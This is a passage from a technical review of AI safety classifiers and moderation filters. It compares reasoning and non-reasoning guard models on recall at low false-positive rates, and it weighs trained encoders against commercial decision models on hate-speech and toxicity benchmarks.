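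*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar result. Its guard model learned from a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. The guard scored higher than the teacher in six of nine prompt tests without writing out its own reasoning.

An operator who has reasoning data can therefore use it to train a guard without having the guard write out its reasoning for every message. However, nobody can read hidden reasoning. Sai and colleagues warn that a guard may inherit biases from the reasoning it was trained on, and that these become harder to detect once it stops writing its reasoning out.

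### Larger models and harder texts

Na is the sole author of the two studies that argue most strongly against reasoning, and the guards in both have at most 3 billion parameters. The LeanGuard study concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters either, but at that size Na only compared the released GuardReasoner with his encoder and didn't train a version of GuardReasoner without reasoning. NVIDIA's experiments go up to 8 billion parameters, which is still small.

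The benchmarks may also favour the encoder. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner 1B while reading only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each conversation, because most public benchmarks use short conversations or put the decisive content early. Na himself says current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. He expects it to help when a policy has several steps, when rules interact, or when the filter has to look something up.

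None of these experiments compares a large model trained by reinforcement learning to reason with an equally large one trained to give only the verdict. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when the verdict is right, so it could learn to correct its initial answer instead of imitating a justification. Sreedhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their Llama guard, and its average F1 fell by 1.1%. They consider this a negative result for their setup and leave open whether other methods would work.

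The evidence on large general models is older and unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 79.6 to 79.9. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored only 74.6. But these models often declined to process the harmful text, with rejection rates of 37% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1-preview. Liu and colleagues counted every rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal", so the scores partly reflect how often each model declined. To save money, Liu and colleagues also tested o1-preview on only about 5% of the items.

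Reasoning makes a much larger difference when a general model has to apply rules it has never trained on. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, tested the open Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On new rules for an online shop, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 49 to 92 and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 81 to 95. On a second test, which widened or narrowed existing rules, the smaller model scored only 7 without reasoning, because it caught just 4% of violations, and 71 with reasoning.

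Even here, training could replace most of the reasoning. The Alibaba group fine-tuned its own 8-billion-parameter guard, based on Qwen3, on examples in which the rules kept changing. The guard gives its verdict as the first token and adds an explanation only if asked. It scored 91 on the shop rules and 75 on the modified ones, about the same as Qwen3 of the same size with reasoning on.

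## Why can reasoning catch less when false alarms must be rare?

A test can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it singles out if the condition is rare. Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned clinical psychologists about this in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test should at least lead to more correct decisions than a psychologist could make from the base rate alone. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same mistake, reports that Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues tended to confuse the chance that a patient with a disorder shows some sign with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the disorder. For a safety filter, the first probability is recall and the second is precision.

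Their standard is very hard for a filter to meet. Flagging messages produces more correct decisions than letting everything pass only if the filter catches more harmful messages than it raises false alarms:

base rate × recall > (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a recall of 40% would need a false-positive rate below 0.04% to block more harmful messages than harmless ones. An operator can reasonably accept a worse ratio, since letting a harmful message through may do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. How much worse still matters, so the table applies three measured pairs of recall and false-positive rates to the million messages.

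| Filter | False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 40.0% | 400 | 9,990 | 25 |
| With reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 13.8% | 138 | 9,990 | 72 |
| With reasoning, default threshold | 15.3% | 76.9% | 769 | about 153,000 | 199 |

All three rows describe the same model, which researchers at Apple tested in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026). With reasoning and its default threshold, the model catches most harmful messages, but few companies would block 153,000 harmless messages to achieve that. When the operator limits false alarms to 1%, the model catches almost three times as many harmful messages without reasoning as with it.

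### The same models with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues ran each model twice on the same texts, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. One was a guard, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training corpus. Five were ordinary language models with no training for the task, and the prompt either asked them to reason or didn't. The other three were models that reason by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. To switch off their reasoning, the researchers put an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's output. The nine test sets, four of prompts and five of responses, contain about 14,000 items, about 40% of them harmful.

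To get a score from each model, the researchers supplied the opening of the model's answer, up to the point where the verdict comes, and read off the probability of each possible next word:

score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe))

If the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "Safe" 0.38, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.38), or about 0.61. With reasoning on, the researchers calculated the score the same way after the model had written its whole chain of reasoning. In a check on one of the Qwen models, the two words together had more than 99% of the probability on average, so the score leaves out very little. The researchers then set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless items scored above it.

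| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
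| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

All nine models caught less harm at a 1% false-positive rate when they reasoned. Two of the ordinary models lost about two percentage points, while the three reasoning models lost between 18 and 24 and the fine-tuned guard lost 26. The gap shrinks as the operator tolerates more false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, the fine-tuned guard caught 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. At 15%, Qwen2.5 14B, the larger of the two models that had lost about two points, did equally well with and without reasoning.

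The results for single test sets are less reliable than these averages, because each set has its own threshold and some sets are small. The rates reported for the Aegis set imply that it has about 127 harmless items, so a 1% limit allows only one false alarm, and one unusual item can determine the result. Stricter limits are even harder to test. At 0.1% false positives, the fine-tuned guard's recall was 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without, but a set needs 1,000 harmless items before that limit allows even one false alarm, and all nine sets together have only about 8,500. The tests also used a separate threshold for each set, while an operator has to choose one for all traffic.

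Na found a similar gap between two separately trained filters. At 1% false positives, his LeanGuard encoder caught 44.8% of harmful text and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. In the million-message example, they would catch 448 and 101 harmful messages. The two filters differ in more than reasoning, so this result alone doesn't show that reasoning caused the gap. The Llama model that Na trained on verdicts alone would be a cleaner comparison, but he doesn't report its recall at 1% false positives.

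### How errors reach the top of the ranking

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to reasoning pushing the scores toward 0 or 1. Without reasoning, many of the fine-tuned guard's scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and so do many of its errors. After reasoning, nearly all of its scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

Chegini and colleagues looked at how this happens by cutting chains of reasoning short after every word and reading the model's probability that the request was unsafe at that point. In one example, they gave the ordinary Llama 3 8B a harmless request for a 60-second YouTube script about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and fell to zero as the model wrote that the video could be educational. Then the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and the probability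 rose to 99% and stayed there. In another case, the whole message was "Hey, I have a query". The probability went from 0% to 99% as the model wrote that the query could be legitimate or the precursor to a harmful request.

In both cases the model's reasoning produced a way the message could lead to harm, and the model then treated that harm as nearly certain, much as people do under Kahneman's illusion of validity. Almost any message could lead to harm in some imagined scenario, including the question about household chemicals.

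The researchers also averaged many such chains, all from false alarms, and found that the probability of "unsafe" climbed steadily. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harmless message counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, so any false alarm that began lower had to rise. Comparing all scores with and without reasoning gives better evidence, since it doesn't select cases by their final score.

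As Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order in which the filter ranks messages. Extreme scores therefore don't lower recall by themselves. If reasoning turned every 0.6 into 0.97 and every 0.7 into 0.98, the operator could raise the threshold to match and catch the same messages. So when reasoning catches less, it must also have changed the order by ranking some harmless messages above harmful ones.

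Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless messages, so a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. Without reasoning, the filter wrongly scores 150 of the harmless messages above 0.5, but only ten of them above 0.85. The operator sets the threshold at 0.85 and catches every harmful message that scores higher. With reasoning, the filter makes the same 150 errors, but 100 of them now score above 0.99. The operator has to raise the threshold to perhaps 0.9995 to keep false alarms to ten, and most of the harmful messages fall below it too. That close to 1, small differences in score are a poor guide to which messages are harmful.

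A likely reason is that the score measures something else once the model has written its chain. Before the chain, it reflects how likely the message is to be harmful. Afterwards, it mostly reflects how well the verdict follows from the chain, and after a sentence about users being exposed to unsafe content, "Unsafe" follows almost automatically. The model's doubt about the message lies partly in which chain it happens to write:

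P(unsafe | message) = sum over all possible chains of P(chain | message) × P(unsafe | message, chain)

A filter that writes one chain of reasoning uses only one term of that sum. If a model would write an alarming chain half the time and a reassuring one the other half, its score should be about 0.5, but any single run gives a score near 0 or 1.

The effect of fine-tuning fits this explanation. Before training, the ordinary Llama 3 8B had a recall of 29.5% at 1% false positives with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on GuardReasoner's corpus lowered recall with reasoning to 13.8% and raised recall without it to 40.0%. GPT-4o wrote the corpus's reasoning chains to fit known labels, so the chain and the verdict in a training example almost always agree. Training on these examples probably teaches a model to take its verdict directly from the chain.

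### Does reasoning raise accuracy or not?

Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves accuracy. Their fine-tuned guard classified 80.6% of items correctly with reasoning and 76.9% without it. Na, however, found no difference when he trained Llama with and without reasoning chains. The results disagree even though the two experiments used the same corpus and closely related models.

Most of the difference probably comes from how each no-reasoning model was trained. Na trained his on verdicts alone. Chegini and colleagues trained a single model only on examples that contained reasoning, then made it skip the reasoning during the test, so their 76.9% accuracy comes from a model answering in a format it wasn't trained on. The same Llama without any fine-tuning was right 80.0% of the time when it skipped the reasoning, so the training made it worse at answering directly. Na's comparison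 is more useful to a company choosing which filter to train, while Chegini and colleagues' result is more useful to one that already has a reasoning guard and is considering switching the reasoning off.

The default threshold also accounts for part of the gap. Accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5, which may suit one mode better than the other. Across all thresholds, the fine-tuned guard separated harmful from harmless texts better without reasoning (average AUROC 0.884, versus 0.855 with reasoning). On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that are mostly harmless, its accuracy was 86.7% without reasoning and 92.6% with it. But if the no-reasoning threshold were raised until the guard flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it would catch 85.9% of harmful ones and its accuracy would be about 94%.

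The raw counts for the ordinary models show the same pattern. When Llama 3 8B reasoned, it corrected 705 of its false alarms and added 63 new ones. It also let through 998 harmful items that it had caught without reasoning, and caught only 45 that it had missed. Chegini and colleagues use this case to illustrate how reasoning increases accuracy, but the model made more errors with reasoning than without it. Reasoning also made Qwen2.5 14B more lenient. Its false alarms fell from 1,762 to 954, and the number of harmful items it caught fell from 4,433 to 3,979. Because it avoided more false alarms than it lost catches, its accuracy rose by 2.5 points. In both cases, much of the effect of reasoning was to make the model less likely to call something unsafe, and an operator can get that effect without reasoning by raising the threshold.

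So the accuracy gain is doubtful, but the evidence for the loss of recall is stronger. At 1% false positives, the fine-tuned guard caught nearly three times as much without reasoning as with it, even though it hadn't been trained to answer without reasoning. A guard trained on verdicts alone might well do even better.

On some tasks, reasoning improves both accuracy and recall when false alarms must be rare. The Apple group also tested hallucination detection, in which a model receives a source document and an answer and decides whether the document supports the answer. On questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 85.1% to 94.8% and its recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made so few false alarms there (2.4% at the default threshold) that the operator hardly had to tighten the threshold. But on DROP, a set of questions that require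 counting and arithmetic over a passage, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% while recall at 1% false positives fell slightly, from 7.0% to 6.4%. Across all six hallucination sets, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was still higher without reasoning (51.8%) than with it (39.2%).

### Can anything restore the lost recall?

To address this, Chegini and colleagues favour running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores. A harmless message that scores 0.99 after an alarming chain of reasoning but 0.2 without one then gets about 0.6, which is below the threshold. Their headline results for averaging come from hallucination detection, but their full results include the five ordinary models on the safety datasets.

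| | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| **QwQ-32B, hallucinations** | | |
| Reasoning on | 85.8 | 39.2 |
| Reasoning off | 81.4 | 51.8 |
| Average of both scores | 86.0 | 58.0 |
| **Five ordinary models, safety (mean)** | | |
| Reasoning on | 77.2 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning off | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Average of both scores | 77.9 | 30.6 |

For hallucinations, averaging beat both modes. For safety, it only brought recall back to what the models had without reasoning, and most of its accuracy advantage over that mode comes from the smallest Llama, which was hardly better than chance on its own. Averaging also means paying for every chain. On this evidence, someone who mainly wants to catch harmful messages with few false alarms would do as well, for less money, by skipping the reasoning. The researchers didn't report averaged safety scores for the fine-tuned guard or the reasoning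 models, which had the most recall to regain.

Sampling several chains and averaging their scores addresses the problem more directly, since it estimates the whole sum instead of a single term. Chegini and colleagues mention earlier research that found sampling necessary to reveal a model's uncertainty, but they didn't try it. Na's results suggest it would help only a little. Resampling the chains changed only about 5% of his guard's verdicts, so a guard that writes one alarming chain about a message usually writes others. If the same share of the Apple guard's verdicts changed, and every change corrected a false alarm, the guard would still flag about 7% of harmless items at its default threshold, down from 15.3%. Averaged scores might sort the remaining errors somewhat better than a single score, but ten chains take ten times as much computation as one.

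Calibrating an overconfident model makes its scores more accurate. If scores of 0.99 turn out to be right only 70% of the time, the operator relabels them as 0.7. This can't recover any lost recall, because relabelling keeps the messages in the same order. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still catch little when false alarms must be rare. The earlier studies that Chegini and colleagues review have conflicting results on whether reasoning improves calibration, and none covers very low false-positive rates.

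Operators who use a commercial model may not be able to see its word probabilities and can only ask it how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with each verdict. Recall at 1% false positives was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% when they used the probability of the verdict word as the score under the same prompt. On several test sets, stated confidence caught nothing. Stated confidence ranks texts in broadly the same order as the word probabilities (the correlation was above 0.8 on average), but a model tends to give only a few round numbers, and if 4% of harmless messages get the highest one, no threshold can flag only 1% of them.

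Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain works better. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. It made less difference without reasoning, but the models still did better overall in that mode. When Llama 3 8B was told to list reasons on both sides before deciding, its recall on the Aegis set rose from 15.9% to about 21%, still less than half of the 44.0% it reached with no reasoning. The limit on that set allows one false alarm, so the small gain could easily be luck.

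### Hate speech on Twitter

In these tests, about two items in five were harmful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how rare one kind of harm is on a real platform. They drew random samples of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, or about one in 345.

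The group then tested widely used open classifiers and Perspective, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, without fine-tuning any of them on the new labels. Perspective ranked the tweets best in all eight languages, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. One measure of this is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet in the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.003. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

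The ranking was quite good despite these poor figures, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 3.2% is 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450 are hateful. Flagging all of them gives a precision of 4.5%, with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of about 3%. On a test set where 40% of items are harmful, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 92%.

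Real traffic also contains more of the harmless text that is hardest to tell from hate. Among the top 0.5% of tweets by score, 38% were merely offensive, with swearing or insults that didn't target a protected group. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful language to report or criticise it.

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, a general language model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. It caught most of the hateful tweets but with very low precision. It answered only 0 or 1, so there was no threshold to raise to reduce false alarms. The prompt asked for only the digit, so this result isn't evidence about written reasoning. The prompt may also have caused some of the false alarms, because its definition of hate included subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the annotators used a narrower definition that required a direct attack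 or the promotion of violence.

Because there are so many false alarms, the group rules out automatic removal and proposes that classifiers choose which tweets people should review. They simulated this with three reviewers per tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour. The system ranked tweets by hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement), where engagement means likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Engagement matters because the top 11% of hateful tweets drew 80% of all engagement with hate. With the number of moderators the company later reported, reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of that engagement, on average over the six languages with staffing figures. In reality, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, and hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets.

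Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is money, not technology. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate would cost 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. Both are below the 10% maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, but covering all eight languages would still cost about $400 million a year for a single category of harm. Most of what reviewers read is the classifier's false alarms, so a better ranking would save a great deal of money even when people make the final decision.

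Operators can tolerate more false alarms when people review flagged items than when the system blocks them automatically, but probably not enough to remove reasoning's disadvantage. Reviewing the top 3.2% of tweets corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, the fine-tuned guard in the Apple study caught 32.2% of harmful items with reasoning and 54.8% without it.

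## How close do cheap classifiers come to the strongest general models?

An operator choosing a filter has to compare finished products, which differ in much more than whether they reason. The comparison shows how much accuracy the operator loses by buying the cheaper filter. That loss depends heavily on whether the cheaper filter is a classifier trained on labels for the task or a decision model working without them.

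### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-5-thinking, a larger general reasoning model, and with the company's internal Safety Reasoner. Two of the three tests use public datasets, ToxicChat and a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022. In the third, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label under every policy.

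| | OpenAI Moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Right under every policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 82.9 | 79.3 | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8 | 81.3 | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 80.4 | 76.7 | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 78.7 | 75.9 | 32.1% |

The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did about as well as gpt-5-thinking overall, and the version six times its size did no better on the public datasets. Training for the task mattered more than size, raising F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models and accuracy on the multi-policy test by more than 11 points. Still, the best model got every policy right for only about half of the texts.

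OpenAI gives no costs or sample sizes for these tests, and the tables include no trained classifier. But it repeats that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its model, and it suggests training one for higher performance on more complex risks. That seems to conflict with its advice to use reasoning where a domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, but the two are consistent if the choice depends on whether the operator has good labels for the complex risk. OpenAI has little reason to overstate its own model's weaknesses, though it doesn't say how much better the classifiers were.

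*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that scores a chatbot's answer while it streams. The guard averaged an F1 of 83.3 on six tests of harmful responses, compared with 80.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and is 25 times the size. The 2.4-point lead is small given that gpt-oss-safeguard's own scores ranged from 63.8 to 93.8 across the tests, and the figures come from the smaller guard's developers.

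### Classifiers trained on labels for the task

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos ran the most useful comparison for hate speech, because they tested trained classifiers, decision models and two commercial language models on the same texts, drawn from four datasets. Dynamic contains texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. MHS (Measuring Hate Speech) contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. HateCheck contains cases constructed to test specific abilities, such as telling a threat from a reply that condemns one.

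Every model in the table except DistilBERT received the dataset's definition of hate speech. DistilBERT, a small encoder, learned from the dataset's training labels instead.

| Macro-F1 | Dynamic (4,120 texts) | MHS (3,203) | HateXplain (1,924) | HateCheck (3,728) | Cost per 1,000 HateCheck texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on the same dataset | 80 | 80–82 | 80–82 | – | run locally |
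| Jev | 82.6 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 96.0 | $0.033 |
| Decider | 58.6 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 73.0 | run locally |
| Laya | 65.5 | 69.5 | 73.3 | 70.1 | run locally |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 97.4 | $0.120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 97.6 | $1.177 |

The trained encoder beat GPT-6 Sol by about 12 points on MHS and by a few points on HateXplain. It lost by nine points on Dynamic, which contains texts that people designed to fool this kind of classifier. On a harder version of HateXplain, which asks whether a post is hateful, merely offensive or normal, even the logistic regression on word and character counts beat GPT-6 Sol, 63.9 to 60.4, on 1,000 posts.

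The advantage disappears when the data change. DistilBERT trained on MHS scored 42.9 on Dynamic and 27.3 on HateCheck, where every decision model did better. The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so Paschalides and colleagues can't say which difference lowered the scores. The cause hardly matters to an operator, because a classifier trained on someone else's labels is a poor substitute for one trained on the operator's own.

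The same pattern holds in a much larger sample of news-site comments. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a commercial decision model on 142,658 comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. (The paper doesn't name the product, but its price per token matches Jev's.) The model reached an AUROC of 0.794 without any labels. A logistic regression on word counts, evaluated only on comments left out of its training data, reached 0.905.

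Yadav also compared more systems on 435 of the comments. The decision model reached 0.785 and gpt-oss-120b, a general model, reached 0.808. A version of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, reached 0.973, and Google's Perspective reached 0.954, but both were trained on this collection and may have seen the test comments. An older version of Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments instead, still reached 0.881. Training on labels for a different task helped much less. Five open guards trained to catch clear violations of safety policies scored between 0.574 and 0.833, with Llama Guard 3 the lowest.

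Newer general models have not closed this gap on every task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on 18 labelling tasks from a 2023 study. That study had fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019, on most of the tasks. RoBERTa beat the best of the 19 language models on 9 of the 17 tasks for which its score is available. In predicting toxicity in conversations, it had a macro-F1 score of 64.6, compared with 63.0 for the best language model.

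Training labels can come from models instead of people. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a training set of 67,452 texts that eight language models wrote in the voices of different personas. Four language models and two moderation tools voted on whether each text was hateful. After training on these texts, DeBERTa-v3, an encoder with 184 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 77.5 on four hate-speech benchmarks it had not trained on. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.6, and the best general model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 81.1. The encoder processed 520 texts a second on one graphics card, 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 processed through its commercial interface.

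A similar method worked for new targets of hate, such as people who wore masks during the pandemic. After training on only 540 synthetic examples, a RoBERTa classifier improved from 61.1 to 72.7 on a benchmark of six such topics, ahead of GPT-4o mini (69.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (58.8). Some of the general models missed almost all the hate speech on certain topics, probably because they classify only attacks based on race, religion and similar characteristics as hate speech. A broader definition in the prompt might have narrowed the gap.

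### Decision models without labels

Dynamic was the only hate-speech dataset on which the commercial language models significantly outperformed all the decision models. GPT-6 Sol also scored highest on HateXplain and HateCheck, but its lead over Jev was too small to be conclusive. On MHS, the open decision model Decider beat both commercial models by at least 11 points. But Decider scored 24 points below Jev on Dynamic and 23 below it on HateCheck, so it is hard to choose among decision models without testing them.

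Jev came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at about 97% lower cost, or about $33 rather than $1,177 to screen a million such texts. Jev looks best in this comparison, partly because HateCheck is easy for strong models. Jev fell 4.0 points short of a perfect score and GPT-6 Sol fell 2.4 short, a ratio of about 1.7. On Dynamic, where Jev clearly lost, the shortfalls were 17.4 and 10.3 points, also a ratio of about 1.7. By this measure, Jev did no better relative to GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck than on Dynamic.

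Both commercial models answered with reasoning switched off, so the comparison shows that a decision model can approach a strong general model that answers without reasoning. It does not measure what GPT-6 Sol would score if it reasoned about the definition first.

Ibrahim and Zaki found a much larger gap. Jev trailed the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points, at a median of one forty-fourth of the cost. On toxicity in conversations, it scored 50.2, while random guessing would score 50.0. Each task had at most 500 texts, and the study used 7,977 in all.

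The study makes the gap look larger than it would be for a typical moderator, for two reasons. Most of the tasks, such as detecting humour, dialect and political ideology, had nothing to do with moderation. Ibrahim and Zaki also picked the best of the 19 models for each task after seeing the scores, which no moderator can do. Jev still had a higher median score than five of the language models, but its price advantage was smaller against cheap general models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost about twice as much as Jev ($0.055 against $0.027 per 1,000 texts) and had a higher median score (61.1 against 58.1).

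*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev on a task closer to a moderator's job: deciding whether a Reddit comment broke one of its community's rules and, if so, which one. The test used 5,658 comments, half of them harmless. Given the rules and five similar past decisions, Jev was exactly right 53.6% of the time. In the benchmark's published results, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful context. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 50%, so the poor performance of both models is a more serious problem than the gap between them.

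On 14,046 tweets labelled as offensive or not, Jev's best F1 was 66.1 and Detoxify's was 65.7, but Detoxify was more accurate, at 81.0% against 74.4%. Detoxify had not been trained on that dataset, so this result again suggests that a decision model competes well with a classifier trained on other data, though not with one trained on the task.

### A comparison on 56 comments

On 56 of the news-site comments, Yadav found no statistically significant difference between the cheap decision model and 13 of 14 frontier models, all set to reason at length. The decision model's AUROC was 0.829, while the frontier models ranged from 0.840 for Grok 4.6 to 0.905 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision model cost $0.000025 per comment, and Yadav estimates that the frontier models cost between ten and a thousand times as much.

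He compared the models with a paired bootstrap, which draws 56 comments at random from the original 56, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in AUROC between two models. The middle 95% of the differences from 5,000 draws form a confidence interval. If it includes zero, the test has not found a difference. Only the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.002 to 0.161, excluded zero.

With so few comments, the test could easily miss an important difference. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends about 0.08 either side of its midpoint. If the other intervals were about as wide, a real advantage of 0.08 would have reached significance only about half the time. An advantage of that size matters because a model with an AUROC of 0.83 ranks the harmless comment above the toxic one in 17% of pairs, compared with 9% for a model with an AUROC of 0.91.

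To show that two models are about equally good, a researcher has to decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, say 0.03, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 400 comments if the observed difference were zero, and more if it were not. Yadav describes his result as a failure to find a difference, not as proof of equality.

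Some evidence also suggests a real gap. All 14 frontier models scored higher than the decision model, which would have had only a one in 15 chance of coming last if all 15 were equally good. The frontier models had to write their probabilities as text, while the decision model returned a score directly. This may have lowered the frontier models' scores, because the Apple researchers found that stated confidence ranks texts less well than a model's internal probabilities.

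### Definitions, thresholds and past decisions

To test whether supplying a definition helps, Paschalides and colleagues ran each of the six decision models, and a moderation model called CoPE, with and without one. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 8 and reduced it in 8, and the other 12 were inconclusive. CoPE scored lower with the definition on three of the four datasets, even though its developers had trained it specifically to apply written policies.

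The definitions changed as many as 28% of a decision model's verdicts. On Dynamic, the definition changed 21% of the verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter version of SemIf, with 7% going from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Some of that 14% may follow the definition better than the annotators did. For HateXplain, the researchers had to use a definition from another dataset because its annotation instructions are unpublished.

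Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether the text targets a group and whether it is abusive, helped even less. It raised the score in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The researchers got better results by choosing a new threshold for three of the decision models using only 200 labelled texts from each dataset, which raised the score in seven of nine cases. Laya's score on HateXplain rose from 73.3 to 79.5, above GPT-6 Sol's 77.6.

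Putting labelled examples in the prompt can also help. Mazzoni and Failla used Jev to match 3,302 sentences to Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Given only the written policies, Jev chose the right outcome for 29.4% of the sentences. This rose to 51.6% when the researchers added the five most similar sentences from a labelled collection. The same method raised Jev's AUROC on 3,689 Bluesky posts from 0.893 to 0.936. Laya often got worse with the examples, so the gain depends on the model. The method also requires labelled past decisions, which removes part of the reason for choosing a model that needs no labels.

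### The newest general models

Nobody appears to have published a moderation test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Papers from November 2026 still relied on older models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat reclaimed slurs, used GPT-4o, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI on social media, used GPT-5.4 mini.

Stronger general models do not always score higher on these tests. In the *PersonaHate* comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.1, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 80.8. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below both the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini.

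Some recent models also flag far more comments as toxic than people do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news-site comments for toxicity, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 label a sample of about 60,000. Crowd workers considered 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%. Even if both models caught every comment the crowd called toxic, Haiku must have flagged at least 16% of the rest and Sonnet at least 21%.

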